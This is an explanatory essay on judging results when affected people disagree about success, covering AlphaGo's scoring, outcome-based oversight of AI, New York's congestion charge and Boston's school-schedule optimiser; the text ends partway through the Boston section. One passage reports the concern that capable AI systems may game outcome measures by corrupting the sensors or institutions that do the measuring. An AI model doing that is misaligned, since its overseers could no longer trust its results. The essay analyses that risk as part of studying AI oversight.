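# Judging Results When the People Affected Disagree About What Success Is

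## Why a game has a winner and a policy may not

A *success criterion* is the standard by which someone calls an outcome a success or a failure, and a *verdict* is the judgment of a particular person or body that an outcome succeeded or failed. Players of a game share a criterion because they accept the rules before they start. People who live under a new road charge or school timetable usually have no common criterion, so they can agree on every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts.

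Disagreement about what counts as success is an old problem in public policy, and it now matters to the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Some AI systems already produce strategies that people cannot check step by step, and one proposed remedy is to judge the results instead. This approach works best in board games, especially Go.

### How Go settles who won

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 by 19 grid, and the game ends when both pass. Under the Chinese rules, they then remove the stones that both agree could not have escaped capture. Each player counts the points their remaining stones occupy and the empty points those stones surround. White, who moves second, adds a fixed 7.5 points as compensation, called komi. The higher total wins, and the half point prevents a tie.

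Suppose a game of Go ends with 184 points for Black and 177 for White. White also receives a komi of 7.5 points as compensation for moving second, so White wins by half a point. With a komi of 6.5, Black would have won with the same final board. Neither player has grounds for complaint, since both knew the komi before the first move. The rules of Go are an *agreed scoring rule*, meaning a rule that all parties accept beforehand and that turns a final state of affairs into a win, a loss or a score.

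The AI company DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo on that rule, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. A neural network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. On positions held back for testing, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself. Its reward was zero at every move until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training made the moves of a won game a little more likely and those of a lost game a little less so. The retrained network beat the original one in more than 80% of their games. Silver and colleagues say this stage adjusted the network towards "the correct goal of winning games", and nobody would dispute that winning is the correct goal in Go.

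*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the successor program, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. Chinese, Japanese and Korean rules give no well-defined score if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries between their territories. The team therefore trained the program under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score any position mechanically, and kept the Chinese rules for matches. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to games with draws by adding a third value, 0.

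The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a second network, with the same design as the self-taught one, to imitate expert moves. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player still defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. A judge who scored each move by how closely it resembled expert play would have preferred the weaker player.

A judge who looked at results would not have made this mistake. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A spectator who understood none of the moves could still tell from those scores who had won. Each game ended either with points the spectator could count or with a resignation, and AlphaGo resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at below 10%. By the time of AlphaGo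 Zero, even expert spectators had to judge by results, because some of its strategies were, according to Silver and colleagues, "beyond the scope of traditional Go knowledge".

### The argument from judging results

The spectator's position suggests a general argument about AI systems that are better than people at some task.

1. A system may become so good that people can no longer tell its good plans from its bad ones by examining them.
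2. Once the system has carried out a plan, people can observe what came of it.
3. Recognising a good result takes less skill than devising the plan that led to it, or even following that plan.
4. The people who judge the result share a success criterion, so that one result receives one verdict.

If all of this holds, people can oversee a system that they cannot match. They can practise *outcome-based oversight*, which means rewarding, correcting or permitting a system according to its results, whatever plan or reasoning produced them. They judge the result afterwards (*ex post judgment*) instead of judging the plan before anyone carries it out (*ex ante approval*).

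Go strongly supports the claim that judging a result can take much less skill than producing it. A game has roughly 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns, so no one can search every possibility, but a child can count the board's 361 points to see who won. The argument also assumes that people agree on what counts as success. This assumption is easy to overlook in Go because the rules define winning. Real cases are the best way to examine how much of the argument holds without it.

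### Process, outcomes and grounded rewards

AI researchers have debated this kind of oversight in at least two forms. In 2022 Ought, which was then building the research assistant Elicit, placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. Builders of an outcome-based system optimise it end to end and supervise only its final results. Ought's example was MuZero, another program that learned Go, chess and shogi. Builders of a process-based system break the task into steps that a person can understand, and supervise the reasoning at each step. Engineers had similar grounds for trusting the James Webb Space Telescope. They had no series of earlier telescopes of the same kind to judge by, but they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

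A system that advises on business decisions could be trained on either outcomes or process. If trained on outcomes, it would learn to recommend the trades, product launches and hires that look good in hindsight, judged by business returns. If trained on process, it would learn to recommend what looks good in foresight to a human supervisor, who would use AI tools to evaluate the options thoroughly in advance. Ought also described a mixture, in which the system imitates choices that people make beforehand and uses a forecast of long-term returns to decide between options that look equally good.

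Ought preferred to supervise process rather than outcomes, for two reasons. First, outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect for long-range tasks, which Ought took to include policy and governance. Second, systems can game outcome measures. People cannot write down everything they care about, so they train systems on proxies, which do not fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good". For a sufficiently capable system, corrupting the sensors or institutions that do the measuring may then be easier than improving the thing measured. Ought thought either approach might still prevail, but conceded that outcome-based training had the better record in machine learning. One commenter on its post doubted that process-based systems would remain process-based, since whoever ran them would face strong pressure to optimise for the outcome metric.

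Both of Ought's reasons concern the difficulty of observing results, not disagreement among people who observe the same results. The phrase "things are good" also does not specify for whom. Supervising process does not remove that disagreement, because a supervisor who approves a plan in advance also applies some criterion of success. Two supervisors with different criteria will just disagree earlier.

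*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues for judging an agent's actions by their outcomes. David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that AlphaGo used. They object to training on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's proposed action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates, which is much the same lesson as that of the imitation network in Go.

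They propose *grounded rewards* instead, which are signals that come from the environment after the agent acts. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and a scientific agent working on global warming from measured carbon dioxide levels. Human reports also count if they describe an effect of what the agent did. For example, a rating of a cake is grounded if it comes from someone who has eaten it, rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe.

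The world offers a great many such signals, among them cost, profit, likes, pain and energy consumption, and somebody has to choose. Silver and Sutton sketch one way to do it. A separate neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and with the environment, and outputs a single number as the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × (heart-rate score) + w₂ × (sleep score) + w₃ × (step score)

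Each w is a *weight*, a number that sets how much one criterion counts relative to the others in the combined score. Learning runs on two levels. On the lower level, the agent tries to raise the reward. On the upper level, the user's reported satisfaction adjusts the reward function itself. For example, if the agent raises the step count in ways that reduce sleep and the user complains, w₂ goes up. Silver and Sutton expect this loop to gradually correct many badly chosen rewards in response to signs of human concern, though they say perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

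The scheme is plausible for one person's fitness, because the person who gives the feedback also lives with nearly all of the results. It is less clear what should happen when the results affect several people. Suppose a school buys the language tutor. The parents want good exam marks, and the pupils want to be able to hold a conversation on holiday. Exam marks and conversations are both grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, so grounding gives no reason to prefer either, and whoever chooses what to measure also decides what counts as success. Silver and Sutton describe no procedure for users who want different things. They do recognise that games are a special case, with "singular, precisely defined rewards", while reality has many ill-defined ones. Companies that train language models on the preferences of many raters face the same choice of success criterion.

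The school in this example is the tutor's *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf an AI system or other agent acts. The pupils are *affected parties*, meaning anyone whose interests the outcome affects, whether or not anyone consulted them. Silver and Sutton's fitness user is both, so the question hardly arises there.

### What more data can settle

Suppose a clinic that books 400 appointments a week moves its opening hours from 8–4 to noon–8. A year later, everyone agrees on the figures. Missed appointments have fallen from 60 a week to 40. Patients with daytime jobs make 70 more visits a week, patients over 75 make 50 fewer, and other patients' visits are unchanged. The working patients call the new hours a success because the clinic treats more people and wastes fewer appointments, while the older patients call them a failure because the people who most need a doctor now see one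 less often.

Suppose instead that the older patients blame the new hours for their lost visits, and the manager blames a bus route that the city cut in the same month. This is a *factual disagreement*, one about what happened or what caused it, which better evidence could settle. The manager could look at a neighbouring clinic on the same bus route that kept its old hours, or both sides could wait until the city restores the bus and count visits again. If the older patients then return in their former numbers, they have good reason to drop their complaint about the hours.

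Waiting would not settle the original disagreement. Another year of records would make the 70 and the 50 more certain, but the two groups would still disagree. They have an *evaluative disagreement*, which is a disagreement about how good an outcome is that would remain even if everyone agreed on all the facts. Suppose a working patient's visit counts as 1 and an older patient's visit counts as w. The new hours then change the clinic's score by 70 − 50w, which is a gain if w is below 1.4 and a loss if w is above it. The groups disagree about w, and the clinic can't determine w by counting, as it can the 70 and the 50.

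Real disputes tend to mix the two kinds. If the records also showed that older patients were ending up in hospital after the visits they did not make, some of the working patients might change their minds, and to that extent the dispute would have been about facts. A rough test is to ask each side what finding would change its verdict, because more data will not help if the honest answer is "none".

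In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber contrasted public planning problems, which they called wicked, with tame problems such as those of mathematics and chess. They claimed that solutions to planning problems are good or bad rather than true or false, and that there is no immediate or ultimate test of them.

The claim about good and bad fits the clinic's missing w. The claim about tests rests partly on a different point, that a policy never reaches a final position. In Go, both players pass and the counting starts, but the clinic's hours keep having effects for as long as they are in place, and a verdict after one year may look odd after five. The claim about tests is perhaps too strong to hold universally. The patients could have agreed in advance to judge the new hours after twelve months by the number of missed appointments, which would have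 given them a test of sorts. But they would have had to agree on this themselves, and the older patients might well have refused.

A *baseline* is the situation with which someone compares an outcome. Compared with the clinic's old hours, the new ones have lost the older patients 50 visits a week. But if the clinic's only doctor would otherwise have resigned, the baseline is no clinic at all, and the same patients have gained. *Standing* is the recognised right to have one's verdict count. A board that polls only registered patients denies standing to people who never registered because the old hours did not suit them, and the change may help those people most.

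An *aggregation rule* is a procedure for turning many people's verdicts into one. A majority vote among the patients would have favoured whichever group was larger, while a rule requiring both groups' consent would have kept the old hours. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off, each by their own judgment. The new hours were not a Pareto improvement, but adding an evening session to the old hours might be, if the clinic could find a doctor glad to work it and somebody who did not mind paying for it.

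## New York's congestion charge: the same measurements and opposite verdicts

On 5 January 2025 New York became the first American city to charge vehicles for entering a central zone. The zone covers Manhattan's streets at and below 60th Street, except the highways along the two rivers. The toll for a car is $9 a day at peak times, from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. at weekends, and a quarter of that overnight. The toll for trucks and buses is $14.40 to $21.60 depending on size, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City’s Congestion Pricing Program*, while passengers pay 75 cents on each taxi trip and $1.50 on each Uber or Lyft trip. 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC* reports that the car toll will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

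The money goes to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state agency that runs the city's subways and buses. A 2019 state law requires the toll to raise enough to fund $15 billion of the MTA's capital projects. When New York applied for federal permission that year, it named five goals: less congestion, cleaner air, lasting funding for transit, more transit riders, and better travel options for low-income residents. Judge Lewis Liman sets out this history in the main court ruling on the toll, *Metropolitan Transportation Authority v. Duffy* (2026).

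New York needed federal permission for the toll because federal law bans tolls, with some exceptions, on roads built with federal aid. The Federal Highway Administration gave it in an agreement dated 21 November 2024, which also listed targets for judging the toll. In the first phase, vehicle miles driven in the zone should fall by 6.4%, the number of vehicles entering should fall by 13.4%, and more people should enter by transit. By the third phase, the two reductions should reach 8.9% and 17%.

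These targets come fairly close to an agreed scoring rule. But only state, city and federal agencies signed the agreement, so the drivers who pay the toll never accepted the targets. There are also three targets, with no formula for combining them into one score.

### What the first-year figures compare

Most of the traffic figures come from the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers the first nine or ten months of tolling. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues measured speeds separately with Google Maps data in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2025). A Cornell University study of air quality, reported by Smart Cities Dive, reached different results from the New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026).

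| Measure | Change | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering | down 11% | an estimate of 2025 without the toll | MTA |
| Miles driven in the zone | down 7.1% | the same months of 2024 | MTA |
| Peak-hour speed in the zone and on the riverside highways | up 4.6% | the same months of 2024 | MTA |
| Weekday morning speed on bridges and tunnels into the zone | up 23% | the same months of 2024 | MTA |
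| Speed in the zone | up 11% | a modelled New York without the toll | Cook and colleagues |
| Daily maximum of fine particles in the zone | down 22% | a projection without the toll | Cornell, in Smart Cities Dive |
| Fine particles and three other pollutants | no significant change | a projection without the toll | New York City Health Department |

The best-known figure, 27 million fewer vehicles in the first year, appears in the governor's anniversary announcement, the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026). It is the difference between the tolling system's count and an estimate. The MTA based the estimate on the roughly 640,000 vehicles that entered on a typical October weekday in 2022 and 2023, then adjusted for weekends and seasonal changes in traffic. For October 2025, the estimate was 638,800 vehicles a day and the count was 571,770.

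The estimate allows for the seasons but otherwise assumes that traffic in 2025 would have matched traffic in 2022 and 2023. The 11% is therefore too low if traffic had been growing and too high if it had been shrinking. According to slides from a Transportation Research Board webinar, the MTA published this baseline for the first year and no longer maintains it, so judging later years will require a new one.

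The size of the fall in miles driven is uncertain. The data company StreetLight produced two estimates from different sources, and the MTA averaged them. The monthly values imply a fall of 3.7% on one model and 10.5% on the other. The average fall is 7.1% for the zone alone, but 5.8% if the riverside highways and the crossings are included, as they were in the forecasts made before the toll.

The agreement's target was 6.4%, so the toll met it in the first area but not in the second. The number of vehicles entering fell by 11%, short of the 13.4% target. Transit use rose, with 9% more subway trips into the zone, although the MTA says this continued an earlier trend. Governor Kathy Hochul nonetheless said that the toll had met or exceeded expectations "by every measure".

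The two figures for speed in the zone, 4.6% and 11%, can both be right because they use different comparisons. The MTA compared speeds with those in 2024. Cook and colleagues used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places chosen because it tracked New York closely before the toll, and treated the gap that opened afterwards as the toll's effect. An early version of their study compared New York with Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore.

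Suppose traffic moved at 8.4 miles an hour in 2024 and would have slowed to 8.0 in 2025 without the toll. A measured speed of 8.8 would then be about 5% faster than the year before and 10% faster than it would have been without the toll. The 10% figure is better for judging what the toll did, though the 5% figure is closer to what a driver remembers. The two published figures probably also differ partly because they use different roads, hours and data.

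Researchers had to look outside New York because the region has no good comparison group. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) points out that the toll affects nearly all of the region's travellers, directly or indirectly. For example, a commuter who never drives may still find the subway fuller and the bus quicker.

The air-quality studies differ on a factual question, whether the toll reduced pollution. The Cornell study covered the first six months and found daily maximums of fine particles 22% below its projection. The Health Department used a full year of data and, after allowing for weather, found no significant effect in the zone. It estimated what pollution elsewhere would have been without the toll by using a monitoring site beside the Van Wyck Expressway, where it expected the toll to leave traffic unchanged.

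The Health Department's result is easier to believe. Traffic produces only about 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions, so cutting traffic by a tenth should lower those emissions by 1% to 2%. The comparison isn't exact, because daily maximums beside busy streets can change more than neighbourhood averages. But Cook and colleagues also found little effect on air quality, and the MTA's own evaluation found no significant change, though the governor's announcement still cited the 22% figure.

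### Who disputes what

Governor Hochul and the MTA judge the toll by the goals they set for it, chiefly traffic and money. They have a strong case on money, since net revenue for the first year exceeded $550 million, against a projection of $500 million. Hochul was once less sure that the benefits outweighed the cost to drivers. In June 2024 she paused the toll just before it was to start, citing the cost of living, and she brought it back at a lower rate after that November's election, as Land Line's *Court shuts down Trump’s bid to end NYC congestion pricing* (2026) recounts.

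The US Department of Transportation reached the opposite verdict six weeks after the toll began. In a letter of 19 February 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy objected that many drivers had no toll-free way into the zone and that New York had designed the toll mainly to raise money for transit. In April he added that drivers were paying again for roads their taxes had already funded, and that the toll was hardest on low- and middle-income people.

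The dispute is mostly about which criteria to use and who bears the cost. The MTA counts the $550 million in revenue as a success, while Duffy treats the pursuit of revenue as a fault, so a better estimate of the revenue would not resolve their disagreement. President Trump's description of Manhattan as a "ghost town," by contrast, is a claim people can check, and Cook and colleagues found little effect on foot traffic or consumer spending.

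New Jersey sued before the toll began, objecting both to its likely effects and to who would bear them. Fisher (2024), in *Federal judge guts lawsuits challenging NYC’s congestion pricing*, reports that the state complained of harm to its environment and its poorer communities, and of too little money to offset that harm. The traffic evidence since then has largely gone against the state's complaints. Morning speeds through the Holland Tunnel from New Jersey rose from 10.8 to 16.2 miles an hour, and CleanTechnica (2026) reports delays down 14% in twelve municipalities of Bergen County. But New Jersey commuters still pay a toll that funds New York's subways, and faster traffic doesn't show whether that is fair.

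For drivers from outside the zone, the verdict depends on whether they have to enter it. Cook and colleagues found that speeds also rose on roads beyond the zone. Untolled trips far outnumber tolled ones, so small time savings on them make up most of the total benefit to drivers. A suburban driver who never goes to Manhattan can gain without paying anything. The United Federation of Teachers, which also sued, spoke for members who live where there is little or no public transport and who have to pay the toll. The total would show a benefit to drivers as a group, but it would not compensate those members.

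Truckers make a similar complaint. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which supports ending the toll, says federal limits on working hours and customers' delivery times often force its members to drive at the busiest hours, according to Land Line's *DOT takes new route in congestion pricing battle with New York*. The MTA reports that truck speeds in and around the zone rose by 5.6%. A trucker could accept that figure and still think the extra speed isn't worth the $21.60 toll.

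Matthew Daus, a transport specialist at the City University of New York, defended taxis and hired cars in amNewYork. He accepts that fewer vehicles enter the zone and that the toll raises a lot of money. But he objects that taxi, Uber and Lyft trips supplied about 27% of the revenue, or $150 million, because he thinks a charge meant to discourage private cars should favour shared vehicles. He also warns that the cost will drive passengers away, which is a factual prediction, and the early evidence on it is mixed. Daily yellow-taxi trips to, from and within the zone rose by 17.3%, while Uber and Lyft trips fell by 4.5%. The MTA attributes much of the shift to changes in the industry that began before the toll.

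People who live in the zone also disagree. Before the toll began, residents of one Manhattan neighbourhood were among those who sued for a fuller environmental review. A year after it began, Assemblymember Tony Simone said that his constituents in the zone had less noise, less pollution and more business. City records support him on noise, since complaints about vehicles fell by 17%, but the evidence on pollution is weak. His statement was part of the governor's announcement, which was unlikely to include residents who disagreed.

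Daus also thinks one year is too short for a verdict, and several facts support him. In March 2025, weekday speeds were 8.6% higher than a year earlier, but in October they were 2.1% higher. The toll has not yet reached its higher rates, and most of the transit improvements will take years to build. A commuter who has paid since January 2025 may reasonably want a verdict before the new subway stations open, and the MTA may reasonably want to wait until afterwards.

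### What voters said

In Siena College polls, support for the toll varied by place of residence. In December 2024, before the toll began, voters across New York State opposed it by 51% to 29% (Streetsblog Mass, 2026). By March 2025, state voters favoured ending it by 40% to 33%, but city voters favoured keeping it by 42% to 35%. The statewide gap narrowed to 41% to 39% in May. In June, Siena College (2025) found that it had widened to 44% to 37%, and that city voters still favoured keeping the toll while suburban voters favoured ending it.

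The MTA's chair, Janno Lieber, says that public opinion has shifted fast. The change between December and March suggests that some people warmed to the toll once they had seen it working, but the two results are not strictly comparable. The December figures show how many voters supported or opposed the toll, while the March figures show how many wanted to keep or end it. Before asking in March, the pollsters told voters that Hochul said the toll was working and that Trump called it an unfair tax, according to NY1 (2025). Some answers may reflect what voters thought of Hochul and Trump. Citywide figures also tell us little about the views of people who live inside the zone.

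### The MTA as judge of its own toll

Daus understandably wants an evaluation that is independent of the MTA, which receives the money, chose the baseline for vehicles entering, and has a strong interest in the toll's survival. The MTA plans to borrow most of the $15 billion against toll revenue, and The Bond Buyer reports that it has held back long-term bonds while the lawsuits continue. Its evaluation opens with a message from Lieber that ends "We're not going back." The executive summary concludes that the toll is meeting its objectives but doesn't mention the agreement's target of a 13.4% fall in entries. It also gives the 7.1% fall in miles driven, while the 5.8% figure appears in a later chapter.

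There are some good replies. The federal agreement requires an affiliate of the MTA and the city's transport department to monitor the toll for at least ten years, or for as long as it lasts. It also requires an annual audit of the revenue and lets the Federal Highway Administration inspect the records. The MTA publishes its vehicle counts, so critics can compare them with a different baseline. It took its data on speeds and miles from outside companies, and it reported the disappointing result on air quality. Cook and colleagues, working separately, found a larger gain in speed than the MTA did. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* reports that ambulance travel times near the 60th Street boundary fell by about 5% to 6%, a benefit that was not among the five goals.

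The measurements therefore look fairly sound, and the MTA's self-interest shows more in what it chose to emphasise. The Health Department's study has a similar weakness. It found no significant effect on air quality in the zone, but then said that reduced congestion and investment in transit "clearly demonstrate the overall benefit of the program", which its pollution monitors could not have shown. An independent evaluator might choose better baselines and put the missed target on the first page, but would still have to decide how to weigh one person's faster journey against another's $9 charge.

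### Process, programme and politics

In *Policy Success, Policy Failure and Grey Areas In-Between* (2010), the political scientist Allan McConnell divides policy into process, programme and politics, which offers a way to separate some of these verdicts. The process succeeds if the government gets its policy adopted with its goals intact and by means people accept as legitimate. The programme succeeds if it meets its objectives and benefits the people it was meant to benefit. The politics succeed if the policy helps the government's reputation, electoral prospects or control of the agenda.

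McConnell rates each part on a five-point scale: success, resilient success, conflicted success, precarious success and failure. The parts can conflict. A popular measure may achieve nothing, and a government may lose the public's trust by rushing through a useful programme.

New York's process was slow but thorough. The state legislature passed the law, and the federal environmental review took four years and produced a record of more than 45,000 pages. ABC7 New York's *Federal judge rules NYC's congestion pricing can continue, ending lengthy legal battle* quotes Liman as writing that "the democratic process worked." New Jersey commuters could reply that they could not vote for the legislature that imposed the toll.

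As a programme, the toll succeeded on revenue and speed, but it reduced the number of vehicles entering by less than intended and did little for air quality. Its political success is harder to judge. Streetsblog Mass, which favours such tolls, calls it a clear political success for Hochul by the end of 2025. But the state's voters leaned towards ending it in summer 2025, and the president was still trying to end it. Overall, the toll seems to fit what McConnell calls a "conflicted success", a policy that achieves some of its goals and remains controversial.

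The framework explains how Hochul could benefit politically from a toll that missed one of its targets. It is less useful for understanding the dispute between Hochul and Duffy, because it judges a policy largely against the goals of its makers. McConnell acknowledges that people who never shared those goals may see a failure even when the policy achieves them.

### What the courts decided

The courts have repeatedly allowed the toll to stand without judging whether it is a success, although its supporters sometimes cite the rulings alongside the traffic figures as further evidence that it is. In June 2024, for example, Judge Liman rejected claims that the federal environmental review was inadequate. He had to decide whether the agencies had examined the toll's likely effects closely enough, which they could have done whether or not the policy was good.

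On 19 February 2025 Duffy withdrew federal approval in his first letter, on the ground that Congress had never authorised a toll of this kind. The MTA sued the same day, which began the central case. In April Duffy threatened to withhold federal approvals and money if New York kept charging. On 28 May Liman barred the department from acting on the letters while the case continued. For that ruling he had to weigh the public interest, and he counted reduced congestion and shorter commutes in the toll's favour.

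In his final ruling, on 3 March 2026, Liman held that Congress had allowed tolls of this kind and that Duffy could end the agreement only on the terms written in it. None of those terms let a new administration withdraw because its priorities had changed. Liman cancelled the letters but refused a permanent injunction because he had no evidence that Duffy would disobey the ruling. He mentioned the MTA's claim that the toll was a success, as a sign that the two sides were still in conflict, but did not say whether he agreed with it.

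Liman did not decide whether a breach of the agreement could justify ending it. The federal lawyers had not argued that New York had broken any term, so he did not need to compare the 11% fall in vehicles with the target of 13.4%. If the agreement had allowed withdrawal for a change of priorities, Duffy might have been able to end the toll even if it had met every target.

The department appealed on 1 May 2026. In July the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected a separate challenge by two suburban counties, which had argued that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel (Chiem 2026, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). That ruling too concerned legal rights, and it did not settle whether the toll is good for the counties' residents.

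In its own appeal, the department makes two main arguments, which Streetsblog New York City's *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (2026) describes with open hostility. The first is that the case is a contract dispute and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court. The second is that an agency has an inherent power to reconsider its approvals when circumstances or priorities change. New York's agencies replied in September that the federal government may not abandon such agreements without justification, according to *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing* (Chiem, 2026).

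In November the department announced $100 million in grants for reducing congestion. Its press release listed congestion and cordon pricing among the eligible projects, but the department later deleted those words from the online version. Streetsblog New York City's *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026) reports that the MTA's lawyer wrote to the appeals court on 20 November that the grants made it hard to see which priorities had changed. The appeal was still pending at the end of November. If the court accepts the argument about inherent power, the department could end the toll without having to show that it had failed.

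## School start times in Boston and San Francisco: an optimiser that met its objectives and was rejected

Boston came closer than New York to having an agreed scoring rule. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee, which oversees the city's public schools, voted unanimously that future school start times should meet a list of criteria. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already used an algorithm to find a schedule that met those criteria well. By 22 December the school district had withdrawn the schedule because so many parents objected.

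### The problem Boston gave the researchers

A school bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times. For example, one bus could serve three schools that start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. If all three started at 8:30, the district would need three buses. Boston had spread its schools across these three slots since 1990. Under the original policy, schools were supposed to rotate between slots every five years, but nobody enforced this, and most schools kept their 1990 times.

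Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the problems with those times. About 74% of high-school students started before 8:00. Changes in the body clock during puberty make it hard for teenagers to fall asleep early, and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends starting at 8:30 or later. A third of elementary-school students finished after 4:00. Poorer high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30, and research suggests that early starts harm them most.

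Officials wanted to correct all this without spending more on buses, which already took over a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget. Will Eger, who worked on transport for the district, told K-12 Dive that officials did not know how to change the times without raising transport costs. So the district held an open competition in 2017. Dimitris Bertsimas, an MIT professor, won it with two of his doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

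### From bus routes to start times

The team first wrote a program that plans bus routes for start times the district has already fixed. It works in four steps.

1. It assigns each student to a stop within an allowed walking distance, using as few stops as it can without making students walk too far.
2. It builds many possible trips for each school. Each trip begins at a random stop and grows by whichever stop lengthens it least, until the bus is full or the ride is too long. The program then picks a set of trips that covers every stop.
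3. It repeats the second step with different settings, so that each school has several sets of routes, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that the whole district needs as few buses as possible.
4. It joins the chosen trips into a full day's work for each bus.

The third step matters most because the best routes for one school may leave buses in the wrong place for the next. In simulations, giving the program two sets of routes per school instead of one improved its results by about 20%. For Boston, it found routes that needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the district's hand-drawn routes. The district removed 50 buses in the first year and saved about $5 million, while the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes.

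Choosing start times is harder, because every change of times calls for new routes. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, quotes a count of possible schedules that runs to a 1 followed by 120 zeros in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. The team needed a quick estimate of what each schedule would cost in buses, so it scored how well pairs of trips fit together. If one bus can make both trips with a gap of g minutes between them, and T is the longest useful gap, then

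cost of the pair = −(1 − g/T) when g is less than T, and 0 otherwise.

With T at 30 minutes, a pair of trips scores −1 if there is no gap between them, −0.5 if the gap is 15 minutes, and 0 if it is 30 minutes or more. The total over all pairs roughly measures how well a schedule reuses its buses. Another term keeps too many schools from bunching in the middle of the morning.

Buses were only one consideration. "School start time is not only about busing," Martin told Education Week (2019), pointing to parents' lives, teenagers' health and fairness. The team turned each further aim into a cost as well, and added the costs together:

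total cost = η₁ × (transport) + η₂ × (teenagers starting before 8:00) + η₃ × (young children finishing after 4:00) + …

Each η is a weight that the district chooses. The method is *multi-objective optimisation*, the search for the best option when several aims compete. The formula can also include fairness, for example as the squared difference between two neighbourhoods' average costs. The program starts from an initial schedule, picks one or more schools at random, and finds their best times while keeping the other schools' times fixed. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement, then tries again from other initial schedules.

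The schedule an optimiser chooses can depend on the weight given to each objective. Suppose a high school of 900 students can move from 7:30 to 8:30 only if the district adds ten buses. If each early-starting teenager counts as 1 and each added bus as 50, the move raises the score by 900 − 500 = 400. If each bus counts as 100, the move lowers it by 100, and the school stays at 7:30. Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of such trade-offs for Boston and found that the city could reduce both early high-school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost.

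### Turning preferences into numbers

In autumn 2016 the district asked parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite scored 0. They averaged these scores within each school, giving each parent twice the weight of a staff member, and then averaged across schools, weighted by enrolment. For schools with few replies, they added three imaginary parents with the city's average opinions.

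The rescaling was meant to correct for people who rate everything high or everything low, but it also hides how much a time matters to someone. A parent who gave 7:15 a 6 and every other time a 7 ends up with the same 0-to-1 range as a parent who would lose a job over a 7:15 start.

The survey gave the district little guidance. Most people favoured a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but parents disagreed widely even within a single school. Each extra point on the preference score could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Schools with more disadvantaged students also had lower response rates, so the district learned least about the families it most wanted to help.

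The district concluded that every possible start time would have supporters and critics at every school, and it stopped trying to maximise the score. It pursued the broader goals from its consultation instead. It wanted to have more high-school students start after 8:00, have fewer elementary students finish after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-education students, and put savings on transport into classrooms. It also wanted to achieve all four goals fairly.

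Bertsimas and colleagues call this "an objective standard agreed upon by the community", which seems too generous because the district set the weights. Residents may well have agreed on the goals, but even then they could disagree about how many buses a later start was worth.

### What the schedule achieved and whom it moved

The proposed schedule was a great improvement by its own measures. It would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The researchers estimated that up to $18 million could go back into classrooms.

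The new schedule would also have removed most of the inequality in start times between racial groups. Goodman reports that under the old times, white students were the only group whose most common start time was between 8:00 and 9:00, and only 39% of them started then. Under the new schedule, about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started in that hour. The figures for the new schedule are forecasts, since no school ever opened at its new time.

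The forecasts depended on moving most of the city's schools. Goodman reports that 84% would have changed times, and Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) gives the figure as 85%. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and some schools would have finished at 1:30 p.m. Families with children of different ages faced as many as three bus schedules, with departures spread over 90 minutes.

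None of the four goals penalized these changes. For young children, the goals penalized late finishes but not early starts. The program could therefore score moving a school's start from 9:30 to 7:15 as pure gain, because the move ended a late finish and freed a bus for a high school to start later.

### Two weeks in December

The School Committee approved the criteria in advance, so its members could support later start times for high schools without deciding that a particular elementary school should open at 7:15. Goodman describes this as a vote in principle. It left open whether families would accept the resulting schedule.

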